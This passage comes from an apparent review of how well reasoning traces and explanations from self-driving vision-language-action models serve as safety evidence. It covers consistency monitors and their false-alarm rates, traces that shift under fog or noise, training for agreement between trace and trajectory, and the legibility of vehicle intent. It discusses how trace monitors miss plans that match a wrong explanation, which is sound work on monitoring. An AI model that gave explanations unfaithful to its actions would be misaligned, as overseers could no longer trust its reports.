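The best monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones, so 28% of its 25 alarms concerned an unsafe plan. Better detection of inconsistency would hardly change this, because 14 of the 18 safe plans the monitor flagged really were inconsistent but did no harm. A perfect consistency monitor would have raised 26 alarms, 7 for unsafe plans and 19 for safe ones.

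On the road, unsafe plans should be much rarer than 9 in 100. If one plan in 10,000 were unsafe, the 36,000 plans made in an hour would include 3.6 unsafe ones. At the rates above, the monitor would flag 2.8 of those and about 7,100 safe plans, so roughly one alarm in 2,500 would be for an unsafe plan. The false-alarm rate may well be lower in ordinary driving than in this benchmark, because Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety. But it would have to be far lower before an alarm could justify braking. A monitor with this many false alarms is more useful for selecting plans for engineers to review later.

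These figures also depend on the human screening. The full set of 150 contained 17 unsafe trajectories, eight of which had unreliable traces. If a perfect automatic screen flagged every unreliable trace and the best monitor checked the rest, the screen would catch eight unsafe trajectories and the monitor seven, for a total of 15 of the 17. Together they would also raise 75 alarms, 60 of them for safe trajectories.

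Nobody has yet built that screen for this monitor. For a school bus, it would have to catch a trace such as "Proceed since the bus has retracted its stop arm" when the arm is still out. If the car drives on, its plan matches the trace, so only a check of the claim against the scene can reveal the error. That check requires a separate, dependable way to detect the stop arm, and a developer who had one could apply the school-bus rule directly to the trajectory without the trace. The trace is more useful where nobody has written a rule, because it at least shows which claims to check.

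A trajectory can be consistent with a correct trace and still be dangerous, for example by passing an obstacle on the correct side but too closely. Yu and colleagues collected 15 more unsafe plans with reliable traces from hazardous scenes, and 5 of these were consistent with their traces. The lane-aware monitors flagged between 7 and 10 of the 15, depending on the judge. Two simple safety monitors that don't read the trace flagged at most 4, but the researchers say stronger ones might do better. They tested the monitors on recorded plans, so it isn't known whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

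### When fog changes the explanation

A monitor could instead watch for changes in the trace. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this idea at NVIDIA with Alpamayo R1. They altered the images from 1,996 recorded scenes in eight ways: darkness, glare, two levels of fog and four levels of noise. They then compared each resulting trace and trajectory with those the model produced from the clean images.

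In one case, the clean image led to "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead." With heavy noise, the trace became "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention." The model had missed the car in front, but the wording shows no doubt. If the trajectory also failed to account for that car, it would match the new trace, and a consistency monitor would have no mismatch to flag.

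The trace changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 comparisons. When it did, the trajectory deviated by 21.8 meters on average, compared with 4.1 meters when the trace stayed the same.

Those distances are easy to misread. Averaged over all the comparisons, the deviation is 10.2 meters. But the trajectories were only about 2 meters from the human driver's path on average, with or without the disturbance, so the two can't be more than about 4 meters apart at a typical point. The reported deviation appears to be a norm, the square root of the sum of the squared distances at all 64 waypoints. If every waypoint moved by the same distance *d*, the norm would be

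√(64*d*²) = 8*d*.

On that reading, 21.8 meters is about 2.7 meters per waypoint and 4.1 meters is about 0.5. The ratio between them is the same, but the 5-meter threshold that Priyadershi and Frtunikj use for an "unsafe" deviation is only about 0.6 meters per waypoint. A car could exceed that without danger by braking slightly earlier.

With that threshold, a changed trace detected 65% of the large deviations and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. It worked best with light noise, where it detected 79% with 4% false alarms, and worst with the heaviest noise, where it detected 63% with 27% false alarms.

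Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the link between trace and trajectory is a correlation, and their method may exaggerate it. They reset the random seed before each run so that both runs would use the same random numbers. But if the software uses one sequence of random numbers to generate both the words of the trace and the starting noise for the trajectory, a trace of a different length would also change that noise. The path could then change for a reason unrelated to the scene or the content of the trace. Fixing the starting noise separately would rule this out, but they don't describe doing so.

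A car on the road also has no clean image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing traces from one moment to the next, or training a small model to predict large deviations from the trace alone. They haven't tested either idea. A monitor that compares successive traces would need to distinguish changes caused by fog from changes caused by a car pulling out.

### Training for agreement

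Developers can try to remove mismatches during training instead of catching them on the road. *Alpamayo-R1* does this by rewarding agreement between the reasoning trace and the trajectory. It describes motion with 14 labels, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", and uses rules to assign them to a trajectory ten times a second. A left lane change is labeled "steer left", then briefly "steer right", then "go straight".

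None of the 14 labels refers to a lane, so a reward that relies on them could penalize a correct left nudge on a right-hand bend, as the raw-waypoint monitor did. Yu and colleagues based their label-matching monitor on this reward, and the monitor's low score is a reason to be cautious about agreement figures that come from similar rules. But their version may differ from NVIDIA's. Training may also have removed the mismatches that such rules can detect, in which case the rules would do badly on those that remain.

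The Pinocchio reward that Foutter and colleagues used also covers the earlier steps of the reasoning. It is much more demanding than a reward only for agreement between reasoning and action, but the share of outputs that passed every check was only about 4 percentage points higher with it.

*dVLM-AD* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) fills in a template with blanks for the objects in the scene, an explanation, the planned behavior and the waypoints. It does this over several passes, and every blank can influence every other. Most driving VLAs instead generate text from left to right, so the words of the decision are already fixed when the model produces the trajectory.

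In one scene with a vehicle and a traffic light ahead, a comparison model that generated text from left to right output "slow down". But its waypoints, half a second apart, were 1.23, 2.45, 4.67, 8.09 and 12.80 meters ahead, so the car would speed up from about 2.5 to 9.4 meters per second. dVLM-AD also output "slow down", and its last waypoint was only 1.34 meters ahead.

On a set of unusual scenes from Waymo's recordings, the stated behavior matched the trajectory 80.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the left-to-right model. The whole gain was in speed decisions. The difference was smaller on nuScenes, which covers more ordinary city driving, at 87.8% and 85.5%. The two systems had the same driving data and training procedure but started from different language models, so the template may not explain the whole gain.

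Templates can also introduce errors. When dVLM-AD's template reserved five tokens for the sideways maneuver, the model output "right lane change" in 43% of cases, apparently because that was the longest phrase available. Letting the model shorten a blank fixed this. The template also made the model harder to disrupt. An instruction designed to stop the left-to-right model from producing a trajectory cut that model's consistency from 71.5% to 40.7%, while dVLM-AD's fell from 80.1% to 76.6%.

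Filling in words and waypoints together is a drawback for an assessor because the waypoints can shape the stated behavior as easily as the reverse. The two may agree because the model adjusted its explanation to fit a path it would have chosen anyway.

### Making the planner follow the stated decision

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) works in one direction only, from the decision to the trajectory. Its language model chooses whether the car should stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and attaches a number, such as "stop within 16 meters". The planner receives this choice as an explicit input. A fixed rule can then infer the decision from any trajectory. If the car's speed is below 0.5 m/s at the end of the next three seconds, the decision was to stop. Otherwise, it was to slow down or accelerate if the speed changes by more than 1 m/s, and to keep speed if it doesn't.

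A planner that receives the decision as an input can still learn to ignore it. Ordinary training data has only one recorded trajectory per scene, which the planner can learn to reproduce from the images alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore created alternative trajectories for the same scene, keeping the recorded route but changing the speed to match different decisions, such as stopping or slowing down. They discarded alternatives that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. This left an average of 2.7 decisions per scene, and the planner needed the stated decision to determine which trajectory to produce.

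In the CARLA simulator, Commit2Drive's planned trajectory contradicted its stated decision in 1.8% of frames. For MindDrive, the model on which Commit2Drive builds, the figure was 83.5%, or 80.1% on the ten routes used for Commit2Drive. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers interpreted MindDrive's labels. They counted "maintain moderate speed" as keeping the current speed, and most of the mismatches were plans that accelerated under a label of that kind. When they compared only whether the car would yield, the mismatch rate was 19.8% for MindDrive and 0.8% for Commit2Drive.

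Replacing the decision gives stronger evidence because it tests whether the decision affects the trajectory. When Zhang and colleagues did this, Commit2Drive's trajectory followed the new decision in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. When Commit2Drive was trained without the alternative trajectories, its mismatch rate rose from 2% to 25%.

Even when a stated decision matches the plan made with it, the car may later do something else. Commit2Drive's stated decision differed from the car's motion over the next 2.5 seconds in 52.4% of frames, because the model keeps replanning and can change its decision each time.

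Even within a single plan, the trajectory may not match the reasoning, because nothing forces the trained planner to comply. But a monitor could apply the fixed rule to every trajectory almost instantly, without using a language model as a judge.

### Whether agreement improves the decision

Making a vehicle's trajectory follow its stated decision helps only if the decision is better than the trajectory would otherwise have been. Forcing MindDrive's trajectory to follow its stated decision would have made the driving worse. In simulator recordings of an expert driving the car, MindDrive's stated decision matched the expert's in 33% of frames, while its trajectory matched in 71%. When the stated decision and trajectory conflicted, the decision was wrong 71% of the time and the trajectory 13%.

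Commit2Drive's own results illustrate the same point. Zhang and colleagues measured how often planned trajectories would hit something within three seconds, using either the correct decision from the recording or the decision the model chose itself:

| Planner | Correct decision | Model's own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the stated decision (trained with alternatives) | 0.50% | 1.31% |
| Often ignores it (trained without alternatives) | 1.08% | 1.16% |

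The obedient planner had fewer than half as many collisions when it was given correct decisions, but this advantage disappeared when it was given the model's own decisions. The difference between 1.16% and 1.31% is too small to show that obedience did harm, particularly as the second row comes from a single training run. But it fits what one would expect, since a planner that follows instructions more closely will also follow the bad ones more closely.

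Commit2Drive drove somewhat better overall than MindDrive, completing 55.9% of test routes compared with 46.6% when the researchers ran both. But MindDrive's published figure is 55.1%, which would make them almost equal. SimLingo, another driving VLA, scored higher than either, even though its driving contradicted its stated decision in 49.3% of frames. SimLingo had different training data, so the comparison isn't fair, but its result shows that a model can drive comparatively well even when its driving often contradicts its stated decisions.

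The clearer benefit of a planner that reliably follows decisions is that engineers can intervene in them. Zhang and colleagues added two handwritten rules, one for red lights and one for imminent collisions, which could replace the language model's choice without retraining. The rules replaced that choice in 7,375 steps of a test run, and the trajectory followed them in all but three. They didn't improve the driving score, which went from 53.1 to 51.6 on ten routes, but the test was meant only to show that rules could be added.

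A developer could add a rule for school buses in the same way, provided the car could detect the bus's signals, but the rule would control only whether the car stopped. Commit2Drive's decisions cover speed, while a separate part of the planner sets the car's path by following navigation commands. A stated decision to stay behind the bus instead of swinging around it would therefore not affect the path.

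## Measuring whether people can read the vehicle's intent

When a car is waiting behind a double-parked van, an oncoming cyclist has to work out whether the car will stay there or pull out from its speed, position and signals, without access to its reasoning trace. A passenger may have a screen or a spoken explanation, and an analyst may have recordings of thousands of drives. Researchers can measure how clear the vehicle's intent is to each of these people by testing what they infer, without knowing how the model works inside.

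### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that two desirable properties of a robot's motion, predictability and legibility, can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. A robot hand that reaches straight for one of two neighboring bottles is predictable, but for much of the way it could be heading for either. If the hand swings wide of the other bottle, its goal becomes clear sooner, but its path is less predictable.

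The same choice arises in driving. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crosswalk 40 meters ahead of a car traveling at 10 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s², the car needs 25 meters to stop, so it can hold its speed for the first 1.5 seconds. During that time, it moves like a car that isn't going to stop. If it instead starts braking at once, at 1.25 m/s², it stops in the same place but has already slowed to 8.1 m/s after 1.5 seconds, which gives the pedestrian an early clue that it is stopping.

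Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, modeled how an observer might use such clues. They assumed that people expect robots to move efficiently, so a goal seems unlikely if the motion so far would be a wasteful way to reach it. In simplified form,

*P*(goal | motion so far) ∝ *P*(goal) · exp(−*w*).

Here *w* is the wasted effort, which is the effort used so far plus the least effort needed to finish, minus the least effort needed to reach the goal from the start. Suppose early braking wastes nothing if the car is going to stop, but wastes 2 units if it is going to drive through, because it would have to regain speed. If both goals seemed equally likely at first, the observer's belief that the car will stop becomes 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88.

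In an experiment with videos of a moving dot, a robot and a person, viewers stopped each video when they thought they knew the goal. A score that rewarded early correct guesses averaged 6.75 for legible motions and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The type of motion explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

One difficulty was finding out what people expect. The robot motion meant to be predictable matched viewers' expectations no better than the legible motion. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people how they thought the robot would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and another expected it to push against the other object.

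Too much exaggeration also confuses people. In a larger test with 297 usable responses, legibility rose as the motion departed further from the expected path, then leveled off. A follow-up with 90 people measured confidence halfway through the motion. People who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object. Similarly, if a car stopped 20 meters short of a crosswalk, a pedestrian might think it had stopped for some reason other than to let them cross.

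A clear goal doesn't guarantee predictable motion either. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives abrupt replanning and jitter as examples of motion that can violate expectations even when the goal is legible. The cyclist may see that a car is going to pass the van and still be surprised when it lurches forward and brakes again.

Engineers also have to decide which goal to make legible. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of robots that meet people in hallways, distinguishes between revealing the robot's destination and revealing which side it will pass on. The cyclist likewise needs to know only whether the car will pull out first, not where it is going.

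### Scoring what other road users can anticipate

*Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019) concludes that pedestrians may infer social intentions from a vehicle's motion, instead of treating the vehicle merely as a moving object. In its virtual-reality experiment, 22 people crossed a street in front of cars that followed 15 different trajectories, some of which broke social conventions.

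Shinde and colleagues want developers to measure this as Predictability, the counterpart to Transferability in their proposal. It covers what affected road users can anticipate from the vehicle's motion, its signals and the scene before they must commit to a response. This is broader than Dragan's definition because it includes legibility. It has four channels:

| Channel | What it measures | Example |
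|---|---|---|
| Contextual conformity | The share of expected motions that are at least as unusual as the actual one | Of 1,000 sampled ways to approach a van, only 20 are as unusual, so the score is 0.02 |
| Intent clarity | How concentrated an observer's beliefs about the next maneuver are | The cyclist is fairly sure that the car will wait |
| Signal consistency | How long the signal precedes the motion, and how often the two conflict | The car signals left 2 seconds before moving left |
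| Kinematic surprise | The number of abrupt movements without an explanation | The car brakes hard on an empty street |

Hard braking for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van doesn't count as a surprise, because it has a good reason. Developers convert each channel to a class from P0 (best) to P3, and the worst channel sets the overall class. A car with perfect signals and smooth motion would still get a poor rating if nobody could tell what it was about to do. P2 worsens the proposed controllability rating by one level, and P3 worsens it by two.

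The intent-clarity score uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If an observer assigns probability *pᵢ* to each of *n* possible goals, the score is

*S* = 1 − *H* / log *n*, where *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*.

The score *S* is 0 when every goal seems equally likely and 1 when the observer is certain. Suppose the cyclist thinks the car could wait, pass the van, turn into a driveway or park, and assigns these goals probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the entropy *H* is 0.940 and log 4 is 1.386, so *S* = 1 − 0.940/1.386 = 0.32. The score is fairly low even though the cyclist strongly favors one goal.

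The score also depends on how the developer lists the goals, even when the cyclist's belief that the car will wait stays at 0.7. If the developer merges the three unlikely goals into one called "anything else", the beliefs are 0.7 and 0.3 and the score falls to 0.12. If the developer instead keeps all four goals and adds a fifth that the cyclist considers impossible, the score rises to 0.42. Shinde and colleagues therefore require developers to declare the list of goals and keep it fixed for each type of scenario.

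### Clear about the right maneuver, and in time

The formula for *S* does not include the vehicle's actual goal. If the car in the example is about to pull out, the score is still 0.32, even though the cyclist's top guess is wrong. A wrong guess is more dangerous when the score is high. A cyclist who is 97% sure that the car will wait, with 1% for each of the other goals, produces a score of 0.88 and may ride into the car's path.

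Shinde and colleagues add a second measure that does depend on the actual goal. The first-confidence time is the earliest moment at which the observer's belief in the correct goal reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. It must satisfy

first-confidence time ≤ decision time − response margin.

Suppose that at 4 seconds the cyclist must commit to either passing the van or stopping, and needs 1.5 seconds to take in the situation and respond. The car's correct goal then has to be clear by 2.5 seconds. If the car starts to edge out at 3 seconds, its intent may soon be obvious, but too late to help the cyclist. The margin depends on the observer, so a truck driver and a pedestrian need separate figures.

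This test uses only the first time that belief reaches the threshold. A car could pass by clearly slowing for the cyclist, even if it then seemed about to pull out before finally waiting. Testers would need to check that the belief stays high until the cyclist has acted. They also need to know the correct goal, which an end-to-end network may not store anywhere. In a test they can infer it from what the car does next, but a monitor in a moving car can't, because the car hasn't acted yet.

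When a car hasn't settled on a maneuver, clear motion would give a false impression. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) studied conveying a vehicle's uncertainty to pedestrians either by displaying its confidence next to its intention to yield or by building the uncertainty into its motion. Explicit cues such as the confidence display influenced how pedestrians interpreted the vehicle. Shinde and colleagues also warn that a planner trained to score well on intent clarity may commit early to a maneuver that is hard to abort.

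If developers train a planner on these scores, they can't also use them as independent evidence of safety, because the planner may have learned to score well with the observer model without making the vehicle's intent clear to people. Shinde and colleagues therefore require a separate monitor to evaluate how the vehicle actually drives.

Shinde and colleagues provide definitions and formulas but no measurements of what road users infer, and they leave testing the observer models against human data to future work. Until that testing is done, they would let a developer use an observer model if the safety case states the remaining uncertainty. The five different answers about the robot's reach suggest that one model may not represent everyone. Testers could check a model by pausing videos of the car at different moments, asking cyclists and pedestrians how likely each maneuver is, and comparing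 their answers with the model's probabilities.

A car can score well and still make the wrong decision. For example, a car that signals, moves smoothly to the left and drives past a stopped school bus may be easy to anticipate. Contextual conformity might not flag the maneuver if the expected motions come from recordings of human drivers who also pass stopped school buses. Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that human driving data may contain unsafe habits.

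### Inferring intentions from recorded drives

An analyst with recordings of a vehicle can look for patterns in what it does in similar situations. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, use these patterns to infer intentions without access to the driving system. They applied their method to 830 drives from nuScenes, each about 20 seconds long.

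A program first describes the vehicle's situation twice a second using eleven features, such as its speed, its position in the lane, and whether a stop sign or pedestrian is ahead. It also labels the vehicle's action, such as "brake" or "turn left". Each distinct situation becomes a point in a graph, and the links between points record how often each action led from one situation to another.

The researchers then write a list of "desires", each defined by a set of situations and the actions that would fulfill the desire in them. For the desire to let a pedestrian cross, the vehicle is moving with a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead, and the actions are braking and stopping. The strength of an intention is the probability that the vehicle will go on to fulfill the desire from its current situation.

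Suppose that in 50% of cases the vehicle brakes for the pedestrian at once. In another 30% it first moves closer, then brakes in 80% of those cases. In the remaining 20% it never brakes. The strength of its intention to brake is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74. Montese and colleagues attribute an intention to the vehicle if the strength is at least 0.5, so they would say this vehicle intends to brake.

At least one intention could be attributed to the vehicle 75.7% of the time, and the vehicle then had an expected probability of 92.0% of fulfilling it. Much of this came from lane keeping, since the other intentions were rare. For example, an intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk could be attributed only 1.0% of the time, with an 83.6% probability of fulfillment.

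Montese and colleagues calculated the 92.0% figure from the same drives they had used to build the graph, and they describe no test on other drives, so it doesn't measure how well the method predicts new ones. The average also can't fall below 50%, because the threshold excludes any intention with less than a 50% chance of fulfillment.

They could attribute an unsafe intention 6.2% of the time, with an 85.9% probability of fulfillment. The most common was ignoring a stop sign, which they could attribute 3.2% of the time, with a 90.2% probability of fulfillment. This doesn't show how often the vehicle ran a stop sign, because the definition covers any moment when the vehicle is moving near a stop sign, with no relevant traffic light, and isn't braking. A driver who holds a steady speed for a second before starting to brake would meet it. So might a driver who has stopped properly and is pulling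 away, if the stop area is still in front of the car.

The intentions to approach or ignore a stop sign never appeared at night. Montese and colleagues suggest that the vehicle may have failed to detect the signs, the labels may be wrong, or the night routes may have had no stop signs. An analyst would have to check the recordings to find out which.

### Whose intention is it?

The intention attributed to a vehicle depends on the researchers' list of desires as well as the vehicle's behavior. In one recording, another car cut in front of the ego vehicle, which braked. The explanation generated from the graph was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20% chance of strengthening that intention by 0.008. The vehicle almost certainly braked to avoid a collision, but the list didn't include avoiding collisions.

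Missing data can also distort the result. Because the map lacked part of a lane divider, the graph showed the same vehicle starting a lane change later than it actually did. The map also didn't give the color of traffic lights, so the researchers assumed that every light was red. The vehicle didn't fulfill the resulting intention to stop in 16.4% of cases, and most of these failures probably occurred because the light was green.

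The method would produce the same graph from the same motion whether a person, a handwritten planner or a neural network had driven the car. Montese and colleagues refer at one point to what "the driver" does. An attributed intention therefore describes a pattern in the driving and is not evidence of a goal that the system represents or pursues. To find out whether a vehicle brakes because of a pedestrian, an analyst would have to change the scene, as in the object-removal tests on Alpamayo.

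The graph could still help analysts decide where to look. If an operator added "moves off while a school bus has its stop arm out" to the list of unsafe desires, analysts could compare graphs across software releases to see whether the pattern had become more common. That would have been useful to Waymo in autumn 2025, although its engineers couldn't have determined from the graph whether a prediction or a priority caused the pattern.

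### Showing drivers what the car detects and plans

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether a display on the windshield helps Level 2 drivers notice a mistake when the system gives no warning. They put 48 experienced drivers in a motion simulator and gave each one of four displays, by day or by night:

- no extra information
- colored boxes around the objects that the car detected
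- a green line showing the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds
- both the boxes and the line

Every driver went through six silent failures, in which no alarm sounded. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. Depending on the display, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran through the hazard, or both. After each failure, drivers rated their awareness of the situation and their trust in the system. Awareness ratings ranged from 2.3 to 7, and trust ratings from 0 to 91.

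| Display | Awareness, compared with no display | Trust, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | +0.61 | no significant change |
| Planned path | no significant change | +15.5 |
| Both | no significant change | +20.8 |

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analyzed. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with six drivers in each combination of display and lighting, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a moderate effect.

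In their second analysis, Wang and colleagues found an indirect effect, in which each display was associated with higher awareness, and higher awareness with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after the event, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings. Drivers who had just avoided a pedestrian, for example, may have rated their awareness higher for that reason. The paper is also inconsistent about lighting, since its statistics show lower awareness at night but its discussion describes it as higher.

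The trust results should concern designers because drivers who could see the system's planned path trusted it more, without a significant improvement in how often they took over. The system was no more reliable for these drivers, since all four groups faced the same six failures.

The best display may also depend on the kind of failure. If a car detects a stopped school bus but plans to pass it, the boxes would look normal, and only the planned path would show the mistake. The experiment didn't compare such failures with missed detections.

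### What passengers want to know

Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, let people choose the questions. They showed 17 participants six 30-second driving videos each, including crashes and near-crashes, and said that the vehicle was driving itself. Participants could then question the vehicle by text. A researcher secretly typed the answers, using expert notes on each video. The participants asked more than 300 questions:

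| Purpose of the question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| Learn what the vehicle can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| Diagnose what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Challenge a decision | 18.5% | "What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit?" |
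| Learn the vehicle's situation and status | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |

A one-sentence reasoning trace would answer few of these questions. Many are about damage, other people or the system's general abilities, and participants usually asked several follow-up questions.

In a second study, 83 people watched six crash or near-crash videos and took a multiple-choice quiz on what had happened in each. One group received no explanation, another read a written account after each video, a third could question a chatbot running on GPT-3, and a fourth had both. The median scores were 56.7 with no explanation, 58.3 with the chatbot alone, and 65.1 with the written account, whether or not people also had the chatbot.

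The written account therefore helped, but the chatbot provided no significant benefit, either alone or combined with the account. One reason is that people often didn't ask about what the quiz covered. Only 42% of questions in the chatbot-only group, and 29% in the group with both, were about the events in the video. The chatbot answered about 95% of those questions correctly, but only 61% of more general questions in the first group and 48% in the second.

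A separate test covered how automated vehicles work in general. The median score was 68 for people who had both kinds of explanation and 64 for every other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. If a chatbot answers a general question wrongly, passengers could be left with a false idea of what the vehicle can do, even if they find the conversation reassuring.

The quiz tested people's understanding instead of asking how well they thought they understood. However, the written accounts and the quiz came from the same expert notes, and the videos came from a study of human drivers. The result shows that people can learn from an accurate account of an incident, but not that they would understand a learned system better after reading its own account, which might be wrong.

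### Understanding and trust

An explanation can increase trust without improving understanding. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took the mere presence of explanations as a sign of competence and relied on the AI too much. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. According to research summarized in *When2Talk* (2026), explaining why a vehicle acts can improve both understanding and trust, compared with describing the action alone. Telling people how uncertain the system is can also help them judge its abilities more accurately.

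Researchers can separate the two by testing what people do when the vehicle is right and when it is wrong. Suppose drivers watch 20 clips, ten in which the car's plan is sound and ten in which the car is about to pass a stopped school bus. With one display, they step in on nine of the bad plans and two of the good ones; with another, on four of the bad plans and none of the good ones. The second display might well score higher on a trust questionnaire, even though drivers using it let the car pass the bus in six of the ten bad clips.

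## Which kinds of explanation can serve as safety evidence

When a self-driving car stops near a school bus and behind another car, a safety assessor needs to know whether it would have stopped without the other car there. The explanation "I stopped for the bus" may satisfy a passenger, but it doesn't answer the assessor's question, and neither do most of the methods researchers use to explain neural networks.

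### What an assessor needs

Someone looking for hazards needs to trace how a condition on the road leads to dangerous behavior and estimate how strong the effect is. ISO/PAS 8800 describes such a path as a chain from triggering condition to AI error to vehicle behavior. Someone reviewing training data needs to know which conditions are too rare in it. A runtime monitor needs a signal that arrives early enough to act on. After a crash, an investigator has to separate the root cause from its symptoms, since late braking may result from the network misreading a school bus's stop arm a second earlier.

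Connected Automated Driving's *2025 Gaps and Recommendations* (2025), a review of standards, states that after an accident caused by an apparently wrong maneuver, the decision process "must be completely transparent and explicable". It also lists standard methods for tracing AI driving decisions among the areas still underdeveloped.

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification. They concluded that explanation methods help developers find biases and errors but will have limited effect on certification, because certifiers need complete and correct information. A misleading explanation is more dangerous in certification than in development because it may lead a certifier to approve an unsafe car.

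The standards already make some use of explanations. Fresz and colleagues note that ISO 21448 recommends analyzing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data instead of artifacts, and developers can turn this analysis into a pass/fail test.

### One stop, explained six ways

Suppose the ego vehicle stops behind a car that has stopped for a school bus. In this invented example, six common methods might produce the following:

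| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| SHAP | A ranking: brake lights ahead 2.25, bus signals 0.75 |
| GradCAM | A heat map, brightest over the car ahead and the bus |
| Counterfactual | "Without the car ahead, the vehicle would have kept going" |
| Causal graph | Arrows from the brake lights and the bus signals to braking, with a strength for each |
| Causal tracing | The internal feature for "car ahead" carries most of the effect to the braking output |
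| Reasoning trace | "Stop for the school bus since its stop arm is out" |

SHAP divides a model's output among its input features. It calculates how much each feature adds to every possible combination of the others, then takes a weighted average. Let *v* be the planned braking, in m/s², when only certain features are present. With two features, bus signals *B* and brake lights *C*, the share for the bus signals is

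*φ*(*B*) = ½[*v*(*B*) − *v*(neither)] + ½[*v*(*B* and *C*) − *v*(*C*)].

Two very different planners can have the same shares:

| Features present | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Bus signals only | 0 | 1.5 |
| Brake lights only | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

For planner A, the bus signals' share is ½(0) + ½(3 − 1.5) = 0.75. For planner B, it is ½(1.5) + ½(3 − 3) = 0.75. The brake lights get the remaining 2.25 in both cases. But planner A doesn't brake at all for a bus when there is no car in front. An assessor would want the "bus signals only" row, but SHAP reports only an average that includes it.

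GradCAM makes a heat map for an image network by weighting the network's internal feature maps by how strongly each one influences the output, then adding them up. Here the car and the bus are close together, so the bright area could cover both. A heat map also doesn't show whether the network responded to an object's shape or its texture. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applies a related method to learned planners and warns that lighting or weather is hard to display this way. In one planner, the network's structure also produced high values in the middle of the image that could hide the real signal.

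A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) edited a green traffic light to red in the input to a planner that uses one front camera, keeping the car's past motion and route the same. The planned trajectory changed from driving on to a full stop. This is good evidence that the light affected the plan in that scene, provided the edit changed nothing else. It doesn't show what the planner would do at another junction.

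A causal graph, or structural causal model, has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and equations that describe those effects. Engineers can use it to calculate what would happen if they set one variable to a chosen value, for example by removing the brake lights while leaving the bus signals on.

In causal tracing, researchers follow an effect through the model. Motzkus and Bernhard did something similar by replacing internal features with their average values and recording how the outputs changed. Their planner, GTRS, scores candidate trajectories separately on criteria such as collisions, progress and obeying traffic lights. A feature that responds to a car close ahead also influenced the traffic-light score. They attribute this to the training data, in which a car close ahead often means a junction.

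Even when researchers can identify an internal feature, its effect on driving may be weak. Gagvani and colleagues added a red light, stop sign or pedestrian, selected features that responded strongly, and then amplified each one. Braking changed in the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the added object and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect.

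The reasoning trace is the only one of the six outputs that a passenger could use without help, but an assessor would have to replace its text and rerun the planner to find out whether the trace affects the driving.

### Scoring each method against the standards

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) examines which of these six methods could provide the evidence that safety standards call for. It derives 19 criteria from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS (a guide to assuring machine learning), and divides them among seven stages of a system's life.

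The scores depend only on the type of output a method produces. A method gets 2 points if its output inherently contains what a criterion requires, 1 if it does so partly, and 0 if it can't. One criterion requires a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behavior. A causal graph gets 2 because it consists of arrows. A counterfactual gets 1 because it shows only one path at a time. SHAP gets 0 because its output is a ranked list, which has no arrows however accurate the ranking is.

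The scores are based on computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy of questions: what tends to occur together, what would happen if somebody changed something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP, GradCAM and reasoning traces on the lowest level and argue that, even with better engineering, nobody could use them to answer questions from the higher levels.

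For each stage, they calculate

gap = (best causal score − best other score) / maximum score,

where the causal methods are causal graphs and causal tracing. Hazard identification has four criteria: a directed chain, a measured effect size, control of confounding, and a list of triggering conditions. The maximum is therefore 8. The causal graph scores 8 and the best other method, the counterfactual, scores 3, so the gap is (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. A gap of 30% or more means that the stage needs a causal method.

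| Stage | Gap | Needs a causal method? |
|---|---|---|
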